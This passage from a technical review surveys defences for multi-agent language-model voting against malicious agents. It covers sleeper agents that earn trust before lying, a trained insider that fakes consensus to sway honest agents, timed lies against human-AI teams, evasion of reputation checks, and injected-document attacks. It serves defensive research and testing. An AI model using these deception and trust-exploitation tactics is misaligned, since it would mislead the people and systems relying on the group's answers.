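As printed, the rule cannot raise an agent's score after a wrong answer, because r is then negative. But in the paper's two sample logs, some scores rise after wrong answers. The logged figures fit a rule that first subtracts the average share (0.2 in a group of five) from c, with η at about 0.1. Under that rule, an agent that contributed less than average to a wrong answer gains credibility.

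Most tests used five small models, three of which had instructions to add subtle errors to their answers. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a stronger model. When Qwen2.5-7B agents exchanged messages at random on GSM8K, the scores raised the coordinator's accuracy from 65% to 75.5%. The scores helped in nearly every combination of model, benchmark and network, but they lowered Mistral agents' results by 7 points in one test on open-ended questions.

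Some of these gains only make up for a weak coordinator. On GSM8K, a plain majority vote did better than the coordinator, even when the coordinator had the scores. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the coordinator with scores did best. Its accuracy stayed within two points of 31% with one to four attackers among the five agents.

The scheme can cope with a majority of attackers because the judge is outside the group, but it depends heavily on that judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues used the small model Llama 3.2 as judge instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. A judge can also blame the wrong agent. In one log, the right answer was D and the group answered C. The only agent whose score fell had ended on D, while an agent that had backed C throughout kept its score.

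The attackers had instructions to mislead on every question, so none of them was a sleeper, but the rule in the logs suggests how one would fare. If a sleeper contributes 40% of each right answer, its score rises from 0.5 by 2% per question and reaches the maximum of 1 after about 35 questions. If it then lies with the same influence and the judge blames it correctly every time, its score takes about as many questions to fall back to 0.5. The cap limits the damage, since the sleeper never has more than twice the credibility of an agent still at 0.5, whereas a sleeper's lead reached a billion to one when the counter halved weights after every error.

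### Trust earned on test questions

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) use trust weights, set without a judge, to determine how much each agent influences its neighbours. The system's owner periodically asks the agents questions to which it already knows the answers, and sets the weights from the results.

Abedini and colleagues predict the effect with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which comes from research on how people form opinions in groups. In this model, a share ψ of each honest agent's final opinion comes from the weighted average of the group's opinions, and the rest comes from the agent's own starting opinion. When the researchers fitted this model to the early rounds of discussions among language models, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds, depending on the language model.

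Suppose every agent hears every other, one attacker never changes its opinion, and honest agents give the attacker a weight w. In a group of n, the attacker's share of the final average opinion is

1/n + w(n − 1)ψ / (n(1 − ψ(1 − w)))

With six agents, ψ = 0.8 and w = 0.2, the attacker's share is 54%. Cutting w to 0.02 reduces it to 23%, of which 17 percentage points come from counting the attacker's own opinion in the average.

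Trust weights of this kind do not help when the attacker is at the centre of a star-shaped network. The other agents hear nobody else, so the attacker receives all the weight they give to neighbours, however little they trust it. In the example, its share is 83% for every value of w. In experiments on six-agent networks without the trust defence, a single attacker turned right answers into wrong ones in 65% of cases from the centre of a star, 33% in a fully connected network and 24% from the edge of a star.

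The attacker in those experiments was instructed to defend one wrong answer from the start. Abedini and colleagues report that trust weights also make groups more resilient to adaptive attackers. A sleeper, however, only has to pass the tests to gain influence, and it keeps that influence indefinitely if the owner freezes the weights after a trial period. Repeated tests prevent this only if the attacker cannot tell test questions from real ones, so the owner should draw both from the same source and mix them.

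Another approach rates individual messages. Abedini and colleagues cite a 2025 method by He and colleagues that estimates a message's credibility from a model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each part of a text influences the output. As with other checks of the current answer, a sleeper gains nothing from earlier honesty unless the system adds up the ratings into a record for each agent. A long run of good ratings can then outweigh the first bad ones. Testing whether such a record withstands sleepers requires attackers that first earn good ratings and then lie.

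### Turning a persistent liar into evidence

Stan and Napoletano use negative log-odds weights, which count a liar's support for an answer as evidence against it, whereas a lower positive weight would only reduce the liar's influence. Their method, Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation, records only which agent proposed, challenged or conceded which answer. It ignores the wording and the agents' stated confidence, so an attacker cannot gain weight by claiming to be certain.

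The operator first uses questions with known answers to estimate each agent's reliability, which is how often its moves point to the right answer. Suppose two agents have a reliability of 20% and a third has 65%. Their weights are −1.39, −1.39 and 0.62. If the first two say "no" and the third says "yes", the total for "yes" is 0.62 + 1.39 + 1.39 = 3.40, which corresponds to a probability of about 97%.

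A second version of the method estimates an error table for each agent instead of a single reliability. For each possible correct answer, the table gives the probability that the agent chooses each option. This version can therefore exploit an attacker's habit of replacing one particular answer with another.

In the main attack experiment, three different language models discussed each question for three rounds. Two of them were attackers whose prompts gave them the right answer and told them to argue against it, blend in and concede to each other. Between 87% and 100% of the attackers' proposals were wrong, depending on the benchmark. They lied on both the questions used for fitting and those used for testing.

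The table shows accuracy on true-or-false claims, on medical questions from PubMedQA answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", and on four-option questions from the MMLU benchmark. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was fitted to the same counts of moves.

| Rule | True/false claims | PubMedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 36.9% | 20.9% | 43.3% |
| One reliability per agent | 73.4% | 47.1% | 69.8% |
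| Error table per agent | 89.2% | 84.0% | 72.1% |
| Logistic regression | 86.5% | 75.3% | 74.3% |

Without attackers, a plain vote on the true/false claims was right 73.4% of the time. The error table was right much more often than this even with two attackers present, because an agent that knows the right answer and always votes against it reveals which answer is right.

Error tables work best when an answer means the same thing in every question, as "yes" does in PubMedQA. When Stan and Napoletano randomly relabelled the answers to each question, accuracy with error tables fell by 10 points on PubMedQA but hardly at all on MMLU, where the letters A to D have no fixed meaning.

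The method also needs the known answers. A rule that estimated reliability from agreement alone was right on only 18% of the true/false claims. The two attackers usually agreed with each other, so the rule rated them as the reliable agents.

### When the liar changes its behaviour

Stan and Napoletano also measured what happens when their conditions fail because the lying does not show up in the questions used for fitting, changes after fitting, or moves between agents.

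When two sleepers had behaved well throughout the fitting questions, the version with one reliability per agent got only 17% of the true/false claims right, compared with 37% for a plain vote. Its accuracy rose to 45% when the attackers had been hostile in a fifth of the fitting questions, 63% at two fifths and 72% when they had been hostile throughout. The version with an error table has more numbers to estimate and recovered more slowly. Its accuracy was 26% when the attackers had been hostile in a fifth of the fitting questions, but reached 90% when they had been hostile throughout.

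Suppose an operator estimates each agent's reliability from the latest 100 questions with known answers and updates the estimates every 20 questions. If two sleepers turn just after an update, the weighted vote gets about 3 of the next 20 questions right, then 9 of the following 20 and 13 of the 20 after that. A plain vote would get about 7 right in each batch, so the weighted vote's total passes the plain vote's only during the third batch. If the right answers take weeks to arrive, the first batch can be very long.

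The agents acting as attackers can also change from question to question. Stan and Napoletano simulated this by choosing two of the three agents again for each question and changing a fixed share of their moves to support wrong answers.

| Rule | 0% of moves changed | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 73.4% | 56.2% | 5.5% |
| One reliability per agent | 75.1% | 55.7% | 30.4% |
| Error table per agent | 75.8% | 55.4% | 81.1% |

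At 40%, neither learned rule beat the plain vote. The error table's good result at 100% depends on the attack continuing. Each agent is corrupted on two thirds of the questions and is usually wrong, so the method learns to vote against every agent. If the attackers then stopped, it would vote against the honest agents' correct answers. The version with one reliability value per agent does not detect the pattern because it compares each agent with the group's average, which has also fallen.

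An attacker that always lies can still reduce accuracy by changing which wrong answers it gives. When attackers switched between random wrong answers and the most defensible ones after the error table was fitted, the table's accuracy on PubMedQA was 58% or less, compared with 84% in a control without switching. The single reliability lost less accuracy because it depends only on whether an agent is right.

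Stan and Napoletano propose an alarm that compares error tables fitted to successive sets of questions. The tables for two sets without attacks differed by 0.033 on their measure. The difference was 0.074 when the attackers were hostile on a fifth of the questions in the second set, but only 0.036 when they were hostile on a tenth. The alarm can therefore miss a recent or occasional attack, and it still needs questions with known answers.

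### Checking the current answer as well as the record

A sleeper's good record is less useful if the counter examines each new answer before weighing it. MiniRep, the system by Zhang and colleagues, does this in five steps:

1. It rates the quality of each answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to recognise right answers, normally supplies three quarters of the rating. The rest reflects mainly how far the answers agree, with copies of one model counting as one source.
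2. A small neural network looks for signs of manipulation, such as instructions aimed at other agents or false claims that everyone agrees. Using both checks, MiniRep can flag up to 30% of the group's answers.
3. It multiplies each agent's past-record weight by a factor that rises with the quality of the current answer and falls with the estimated risk.
4. It limits the combined weight of agents that run the same model, then selects seven of ten agents for a weighted vote.
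5. After the vote, it updates each agent's record.

The factor in the third step is e raised to 3(q − m) − 8r, where q is the answer's quality, m is the median quality and r is the risk. A flagged answer has a risk of at least 0.9, and MiniRep also divides its weight by 100. Together, these penalties make its weight more than 130,000 times smaller than that of an equally good answer with no risk, which is enough to outweigh almost any good past record.

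A lie that isn't flagged loses much less weight. If its quality is 0.5 below the median and its risk is 0.125, its weight falls to about a twelfth of what it was. A sleeper with 50 times an honest agent's past-record weight would still have about four times the weight of an honest agent with an average answer.

The limit on shared models addresses common-cause failure. Three equally weighted agents running one model together count for at most 1.11 times as much as one. The limit works only if the system can identify which model each agent runs, so an attacker that can register copies of one model under different names evades it.

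An agent's recent-quality score moves 30% of the way towards a worse rating but only 8% of the way towards a better one, and a flag restricts the agent for about three tasks. Agents' records contain MiniRep's own ratings because it does not receive the correct answers. If the trained model rates a certain kind of wrong answer highly, agents that give such answers get good records, and the error bounds for weighted majority voting do not apply.

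### What MiniRep gained on mathematics

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. They used seven attacks:

- The attackers all submit the same randomly chosen wrong answer.
- They search for the wrong answer likely to do most damage.
- They give different arguments for the same wrong conclusion.
- They behave honestly for 30 tasks and then attack on every task.
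- They behave honestly for 30 tasks, after which only a selected few attack at a time.
- An attacker changes one arithmetic operation in an honest answer.
- An attacker changes one constant or boundary value in an honest answer.

These, combined with four mixes of models and four choices of which agents to corrupt, gave 112 test conditions per benchmark. On MATH, MiniRep averaged 61.95% under attack. The best of seven other rules, Beta Reputation, averaged 54.37%. It weights each agent by the share of its past work that earned good ratings.

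Most of this lead comes from MiniRep being better at picking right answers in general, rather than from resisting attacks. The lead was almost as large with no attackers, when MiniRep scored 66.75% and the best other rule, a plain vote, scored 59.25%. The attacks lowered MiniRep's score by 4.8 points and Beta Reputation's by only 0.9. MiniRep probably picks better because its trained model reads the answers before the vote. This advantage disappeared when all ten agents ran weaker models, with MiniRep scoring 35.7% and Beta Reputation 36.0%.

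The experiment does not separate the contribution of the records from that of the current-task checks. To do so, Zhang and colleagues would have to run MiniRep with either the records or the checks switched off.

### Sleepers on programming tasks

The two attacks that begin after 30 honest tasks directly test the effect of a change in behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report them in detail for HumanEval Pro, a set of Python programming problems, in groups of seven strong and three weak agents. The table gives the percentage of all 100 tasks solved when the sleepers attacked on every task after the 30th. EigenTrust bases weights on good ratings minus bad ones, and TrueSkill is a rating system from online games.

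| Rule | Strong models corrupted | First random choice | Second random choice | Weak models corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 45 | 46 | 45 | 48 |
| TrueSkill | 51 | 64 | 56 | 79 |
| Beta Reputation | 75 | 76 | 75 | 80 |
| EigenTrust | 78 | 81 | 79 | 79 |
| MiniRep | 81 | 82 | 82 | 81 |

The plain vote did badly even though only three agents in ten were malicious. The rule for choosing a program favours programs that share a structure. If the seven honest agents all write different programs, three attackers that submit the same faulty program can outscore each of them.

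TrueSkill was vulnerable when the sleepers ran strong models. In this experiment, its weights grew exponentially with an agent's rating, so a good start could give a sleeper a long-lasting lead. Beta Reputation and EigenTrust, whose weights grew more slowly, were much more robust, even without checking the current answer.

MiniRep led in all four of these conditions. In the four conditions where only selected sleepers attacked at a time, it led in one, tied in two and trailed in one, with 79% to EigenTrust's 82%. Its five leads were one to three points, or one to three tasks out of 100, and could easily be due to chance.

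Zhang and colleagues had also trained the checking models on examples of five of the seven attacks, including both sleeper attacks. MiniRep kept a lead of 7 to 8 points on MATH against the other two attacks, which alter a detail of an honest answer and were new to the models. This is good evidence that the checks work on some unfamiliar errors. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers that know the checking models and search for answers that deceive them.

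With ten agents, MiniRep can flag at most three answers per task, which was also the number of attackers. A fourth attacker would always have left at least one false answer unflagged. In practice it flagged far fewer, catching about 35% of the attackers' answers on MATH and 10% on HumanEval Pro, so its results depend more on the quality ratings and records than on recognising attacks.

### Weighing answers given before the discussion

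Zhang and colleagues turned off the debate rounds, so no attacker could persuade an honest agent to abandon a correct answer before the vote. The other experiments suggest that this made the task considerably easier.

When Stan and Napoletano counted only the answers given before the discussion, the version with one reliability per agent got 93% of the true/false claims right despite two attackers. When they included the whole discussion, it got 74%. A single attacker among the three agents led honest agents to switch to its answer 11% of the time on these claims and 19% of the time on PubMedQA. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that an honest Llama agent solved 32% of 50 programming problems before exchanging messages with its team and 16% afterwards. The coordinator with credibility scores solved between 12% and 16%.

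Weights cannot repair this damage, because they apply after honest agents have changed their answers. The counter can avoid it by weighting only first answers, and MiniRep's results apply to groups that vote this way. If the agents debated first, attackers could persuade honest ones of a wrong answer, and MiniRep would count the resulting agreement as a sign of quality.

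## Testing a voting system against an attacker that learns

A defence can look strong because it was tested against weak attackers, like the scripted ones Jo and Park used. A harder test lets the attacker practise, as Ju and colleagues did in November 2026. Their trained insider reduced a debating group's accuracy from 69% to 25%.

### Five grades of attacker

| Attacker | What it can adapt | What a good result against it shows |
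|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Nothing | The defence stops this particular behaviour |
| Prompted, with the history | Its next message, based on what it has read in this run | The defence withstands whatever this model improvises |
| Choosing among candidate messages | The same, but it sends the message it expects to work best | The defence withstands a limited search |
| Trained on the undefended system | Its whole way of arguing, based on many earlier runs | The defence withstands a practised attacker that did not expect it |
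| Retrained against the defence | The same, with the defence in place | The defence withstands a prepared attacker, up to the training budget |

A proof guarantees its property at all five grades. For example, no message can persuade a trusted counter to miscount. The grades matter where the outcome depends on a language model's judgement, such as whether an honest agent keeps its correct answer after reading a persuasive wrong one.

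Many experiments use only prompted attackers. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) gives the attacker a plausible wrong answer at the start and instructs it to defend that answer without hedging. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted three of five agents to collude on a wrong answer. The group's final answer was wrong on 28% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack. Only 3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer abandoned it.

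Such a low rate may reflect the attackers' lack of skill. Ju and colleagues tested several grades in the same debates, using the small model Qwen3-4B as the insider each time:

| Insider | Honest agents' final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Prompted | 61.0% |
| Prompted, best of eight messages | 55.2% |
| Trained, one message | 31.9% |
| Trained, best of eight messages | 25.4% |

A test that used only the prompted insider would have found a loss of 8 points, but a trained version of the same model could cause a loss of 44. The insider, with 4 billion parameters, was also smaller than the 9-billion-parameter models it persuaded.

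### One insider among three honest agents

Ju and colleagues studied two tasks, each with three honest agents and one insider. In the consensus game, the agents started at random whole numbers from 0 to 20 and had ten rounds to converge on one number. A game succeeded if all three honest agents reached the same number. In the debate, the agents discussed multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro for three rounds, and the honest agents then submitted final answers. The insider argued for a wrong option chosen at random.

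The insider had access to the honest agents' prompts but not their internal workings. It practised mainly against a simulation, a smaller model that Ju and colleagues had trained to imitate the honest agents from recorded discussions. In debates, the simulation matched the real agent's answer 75% of the time. When run again, the real agent repeated its earlier answer only 78% of the time, so the simulation was nearly as accurate as it could be.

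The trained insider reduced the rate of agreement in the consensus game from 46% to 14%. In the debates, it also persuaded agents to accept wrong answers to easy questions. When the question was the sum of the numbers 1 to 4, the insider wrote out the addition, gave the result as 12 and claimed that the group had reached a consensus. An honest agent that had answered 10 then switched to 12 and endorsed the calculation.

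A separate language model read each finished debate to identify the attacker. It identified the trained insider in 13% of debates, but it also flagged a participant in 20.5% of the debates that had no attacker, so its judgments were of little use.

Ju and colleagues estimate that about 3,000 recorded debates and 3,000 live ones are enough for the attack, while the strongest earlier attack they tested had trained on about 52,000 live episodes. An operator who lets every member read the transcripts therefore gives an attacker most of what it needs.

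Some features of the set-up made persuasion easier. One of the three honest agents had a prompt calling it "extremely suggestible", and all three had to reply with an answer and an argument of one to three sentences, which left little room to work through a problem. Vulnerability also varied between models. The insider, without retraining, reduced agreement among copies of Qwen2.5-32B from 96% to 21%, but among copies of Gemma-3-12B only from 94% to 75%. The attack also worked on sets of questions the insider had not been trained on, where it lowered the original group's debate accuracy by 38 to 53 points.

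### The same insider against the defences

Ju and colleagues then added trimming, CP-WBFT and Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) to both tasks. Each defence controlled which messages an honest agent could read, and the agent's model then wrote its own reply. For CP-WBFT, they measured confidence from the probabilities a model assigned to its own answer, so the insider could not simply claim a confidence of 1.0. The last row shows a fourth defence, which they tested only in the debate.

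| Defence | Agreement, no attack | Agreement, with insider | Debate accuracy, no attack | Debate accuracy, with insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 14.0% | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Trimming | not measured | 23.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| CP-WBFT | 71.5% | 13.8% | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| SAC | 25.1% | 13.7% | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | not tested | not tested | 71.3% | 68.8% |

When there was no attack, the three filters lowered performance in the debate by at most one point. Under attack, they recovered 7 to 21 of the 44 points lost. Trimming did best. Ju and colleagues adapted it to text answers by hiding the least-supported dissenting answer.

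The defenses had larger side effects in the consensus game. SAC cut agreement by 21 points without any attack, and it did not help against the insider. CP-WBFT raised agreement to 71.5% in a group with no attacker, but the insider removed the whole gain.

The theory assumes that ordinary code averages the numbers left after trimming. Here a language model chose each agent's next number, so the result for trimming does not contradict the theory.

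The comparison of defences leaves out a simple count of the answers agents give before the discussion. The insider cannot persuade anyone at that stage, so any defence for a debate should have to do better than this count.

### Training honest agents to resist

Adversarial training changes the honest agents. Ju and colleagues ran the insider against the honest agents and saved what each agent had read before it replied. For each saved context, they sampled several new replies from the honest agents' model. They labelled a reply "consistent" if its answer matched the one that agent had given at the same point in a debate without the insider, and "swayed" otherwise. They then trained the model on 5,652 pairs of replies to prefer the consistent reply to the swayed one.

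The trained agents were right 68.8% of the time under attack, almost as often as the original agents with no insider present. They had trained only on attacks from an earlier version of the insider. Against the strongest earlier attack, which works differently, they were right 68.1% of the time, compared with 42.8% for untrained agents.

Ju and colleagues note that they never retrained the insider against any of the defences, including this one. The 68.8% therefore measures resistance to an insider that had practised on more persuadable agents. An insider that practised against the hardened agents might find arguments that still persuade them.

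Training can also make agents stubborn, because the method rewards an agent for keeping the answer it would have reached without the insider, even if that answer is wrong. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, so the agents did not become worse at ordinary debate, but a group also needs members that accept valid corrections. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests both whether models resist misleading persuasion and whether they accept correction. GPT-4o answered 56% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly at first, 27% after three turns of misleading persuasion, and 94% after three turns of persuasion towards the right answer. A model that ignored everybody would stay at 56% in both tests, so a tester who used only misleading persuasion would rate it much too highly.

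Adversarial training sometimes greatly reduces the ordinary performance of single agents that use tools. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters completed 40% of its normal tasks before adversarial training and 30% or 15% afterwards, depending on the training method. The paper also states that training on more successful attacks does not guarantee a more robust model, probably because the attacks may all use similar strategies.

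### Studies that retrained the attacker

An attacker can adapt to a defence without training if the attacker's designer knows the defence's rule. Abedini and colleagues built an attacker that answered correctly on the test questions used to set trust weights, then attacked afterwards. It succeeded in 61% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, more often than against a group with no trust weights. Occasionally updating the weights after the initial tests removed much of its advantage.

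*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained attackers and teams of three agents against each other. The attackers rewrote prompts meant to produce harmful output, and the agents earned rewards for resisting them and for completing their tasks. The trained teams kept the attack success rate below 20%, while it reached 38% for other defences. But the paper measured these rates with three existing attack methods. It did not freeze the finished team and train a new attacker against it, so the final test was easier than the training method suggests.

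OpenAI has done the largest work of this kind. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker together with a varied population of defenders so that it would not just learn the quirks of one model. The attacker tried to make a defender follow hidden instructions by editing a single document or tool result that the defender would read. It kept changing its strategies as the defenders improved. OpenAI used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, and it found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

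Wallace and colleagues studied single agents rather than votes. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also studied single agents, training one side while the other is frozen and then swapping them. None of these studies trained an insider against a group's finished voting rule. The strongest evidence on votes therefore comes from attackers trained on an undefended system, so it gives only an upper limit on how well the defences work.

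*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that defences which rely on training both the attacker and the defender need retraining whenever the attacks or the underlying models change.

### One attempt against fifteen

An attacker may also learn during the test. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that gives an attacking language model up to 15 attempts at the same task. The attacker has access to its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, while the defender starts afresh each time. The 21 tasks include protecting a password and judging a paper whose rebuttal contains a forged reviewer's score. All the defenders are single agents.

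| Defender | Attacks that succeed at the first attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

More attempts would raise the success rate even for an attacker that learned nothing. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, Jain and colleagues ran three of the tasks with and without the attacker's memory, allowing 15 attempts each way. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 runs with memory and in none of 36 without it, so most of its success on these tasks came from learning. The success rate was still rising at the 15th attempt, so even the higher figures are a lower limit on what the attacker could achieve with more attempts.

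In another set of runs, giving the defender a memory of earlier attempts reduced the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. An operator of a voting group can apply the same idea by logging repeated or slightly altered requests and limiting how often one user may resubmit a question.

Replaying stored attacks is a poor substitute for testing against a live attacker. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful attacks and ran them again. The attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally defeated, but in only 12% against the other two models. Withstanding attacks collected from another system is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

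### Learning when to lie

An attacker that can predict how much a group trusts it can choose when to exploit that trust. In *Learning to Lie* (2026), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues tested this in teams of three people and one AI assistant. In the paper's 2025 version, 25 teams each answered 25 trivia questions. After discussing a question, each person divided "influence points" among the team members and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points given to those with the right answer.

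For the first ten questions, the assistant answered honestly and was right 75% of the time. For the last 15, it decided when to lie using a model of how the team's trust would change. If the team's most accurate member so far was wrong on a question, the assistant could lie by supporting that person's answer, so that someone the team trusted agreed with the lie.

Thirteen teams faced an assistant whose model was a neural network trained on how such teams had behaved, and their scores fell significantly (p < 0.01). The other 12 teams faced an assistant with a simpler psychological model. Their scores fell less, and the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.12). People shifted their points away from the assistant only after it had done much of its damage, and they did not learn to give more points to their best member.

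Musaffar and colleagues also gave the recorded answers and discussions to four language models and asked them to divide the points. All four scored significantly lower in the rounds with the attack. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, dropped the most, partly because they had scored highest before the attack. The same attack can therefore mislead both people and language models that assign weights based on past answers.

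Every team faced an attack after question ten, so the experiment can't show how scores would have changed if the assistant had stayed honest. It does show that an attacker with a better model of trust does more harm. But because no assistant lied every time, it doesn't show how much more harm an attacker does by choosing when to lie.

### Worst cases, clean costs and stalled votes

A defence should be judged by its result against the worst attack, because a real attacker does not pick its method at random. In the consensus game, CP-WBFT raised agreement from 32% to 41% against the prompted insider but made almost no difference against the trained insider, with agreement at 14.0% without it and 13.8% with it. Averaging over the attacks would hide this.

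A less sophisticated attacker sometimes does more damage. Among copies of Qwen2.5-14B, the prompted insider reduced agreement to 50% and the trained one to 53%. Different attackers also find different weaknesses. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, the best single attacker found 15 distinct successful inputs against Claude Opus 4.6, while three attackers together found 25, though with three times as many runs.

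A failed attempt to train an attacker is weak evidence of safety, because the training may have been too short. Ju and colleagues' debate insider was no better after 40 rounds of reinforcement learning than before, with honest accuracy at 58% compared with 57%. After 200 rounds, accuracy had fallen to 45%.

The size of the drop under attack can also be misleading. Agreement fell by 11 points with SAC and 58 with CP-WBFT, but both ended at 14%, because SAC's rate was already lower without an attack. A report should therefore give the actual rates with and without an attack, next to those of a plain vote.

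Wrong decisions and missing decisions need separate columns. Suppose five honest agents answer a yes/no question independently, each with a 90% chance of being right, and two Byzantine agents always vote for the wrong answer. The group can require either four or five matching votes out of seven:

| Votes required | Right decision | Wrong decision | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0% |
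| Five | 59.0% | 0.9% | 40.1% |

The four-vote rule looks far better when measured by a single success rate, but it produces about nine times as many wrong decisions. Which rule is better depends on whether the group can pass an undecided question to a person.

The consensus game by Ju and colleagues measures only liveness, which here means whether the agents settle on a shared number. Any shared number counts as a success, even one that no honest agent started with, so the game would not reveal an insider that steered the group to a number of its choice. In their version with seven agents, six of them honest, the insider reduced the share of games that reached agreement within ten rounds from 32% to 12%. Within 50 rounds, it reduced that share from 52% to 37%.

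### How many trials are enough

Ten successes in ten trials do not show that a method always works. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a success rate p in n trials, its 95% limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If every trial succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + 3.84). For ten trials, that is 10/13.84, or 72%. A method that fails on a quarter of questions could therefore succeed in all ten trials.

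| Perfect score in | True success rate could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 10 trials | 72% |
| 30 trials | 89% |
| 100 trials | 96% |
| 400 trials | 99% |

The attacker without memory failed in all 36 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 10%. The attacker with memory succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of 22% to 52%. These ranges do not overlap, so even this small experiment is good evidence that memory helps the attacker.

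The formula assumes that trials are independent, and often they are not. Ju and colleagues played 1,000 consensus games in five batches of 200. Without an attack, the batches' agreement rates had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, compared with the roughly 3.5 expected from chance alone. The overall agreement rate was 46%, plus or minus 3 points if the games are treated as independent, or 11 points if the margin is calculated from the five batches. The fall to 14% is still far outside the wider range, but a difference of 5 points between two defences would be little evidence that one is better.

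The debate results come from 400 questions asked three times each. The choice of questions alone adds an uncertainty of up to about 4.5 points to an accuracy of 69%. Repeating the same questions does not reduce this uncertainty as adding new ones would. Comparing two defences on the same questions reduces the problem, because hard questions affect both.

Picking the worst of many attacks also exaggerates the damage, since some attacks succeed unusually often by chance. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, attacks on one password task succeeded in 9 of 15 runs (60%) against Claude Opus 4.6. Jain and colleagues repeated the test with 60 new runs because the result stood out. The new rate was 50%, so the weakness was real but the first figure was probably too high.

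### A test plan for seven agents

Suppose seven language-model agents answer multiple-choice questions, discuss them for two rounds and send their final answers to a trusted counter. The counter returns an answer if at least five agents gave it, and otherwise returns no decision. At most two agents are Byzantine. An operator could test the system as follows.

1. **Set limits before testing.** For instance, the operator may accept at most 2% wrong decisions and 25% missing decisions under the worst attack, and a loss of at most two points in right decisions when nobody attacks.
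2. **Divide the questions into three sets.** Attackers train on the first set. The operator uses the second to find the most damaging attacker and keeps the third for the final measurement.
3. **Measure the system without attackers.** The operator runs seven honest agents with and without the discussion, then repeats both runs with two agents silent. The silent runs show how much harm comes from missing votes alone, so that the operator does not blame persuasion for it.
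4. **Run scripted attackers in every position.** There are 21 ways to choose two agents out of seven. If the agents differ, the operator should try all of them with a few scripts, such as backing one shared wrong answer, telling different agents different things, and behaving honestly for 30 questions before attacking. Four scripts with 50 questions per pair come to 4,200 runs, or at most about 90,000 model calls. If all seven agents are identical, one pair is enough.
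5. **Let the attacker choose its victims late.** In some runs, the attacker should see all seven first answers before it takes over two agents. This tests the adaptive adversary from the threat statement, which can corrupt the two agents with the most convincing right answers.
6. **Give prompted attackers full knowledge.** One model should control both Byzantine agents, know the five-vote rule and read the whole history. It should also have a version that chooses among several candidate messages. Some runs should aim for a wrong decision and others for no decision, because the best tactics differ.
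7. **Train attackers on the undefended group.** The operator should train several from different starting points and keep all of them, since a single run may fail by bad luck.
8. **Freeze the defence and retrain the attackers against it.** Training should continue until their success rate stops rising. If the budget runs out first, the report should say so and give the budget. Any later change to the defence means repeating this step.
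9. **Measure the worst attackers on the third set.** With 400 new questions, two wrong decisions give an upper limit of 1.8%, which meets the 2% target. Three give 2.2%, which does not. The operator should run the most damaging attacker for wrong decisions and the most damaging one for missing decisions, and compare both results with a plain count of first answers under attack.

If the system stays within its limits in step 7 but exceeds them in step 8, its safety depends on attackers not knowing the defence. The operator should then assume that this protection will end once an attacker has practised enough against the live system.
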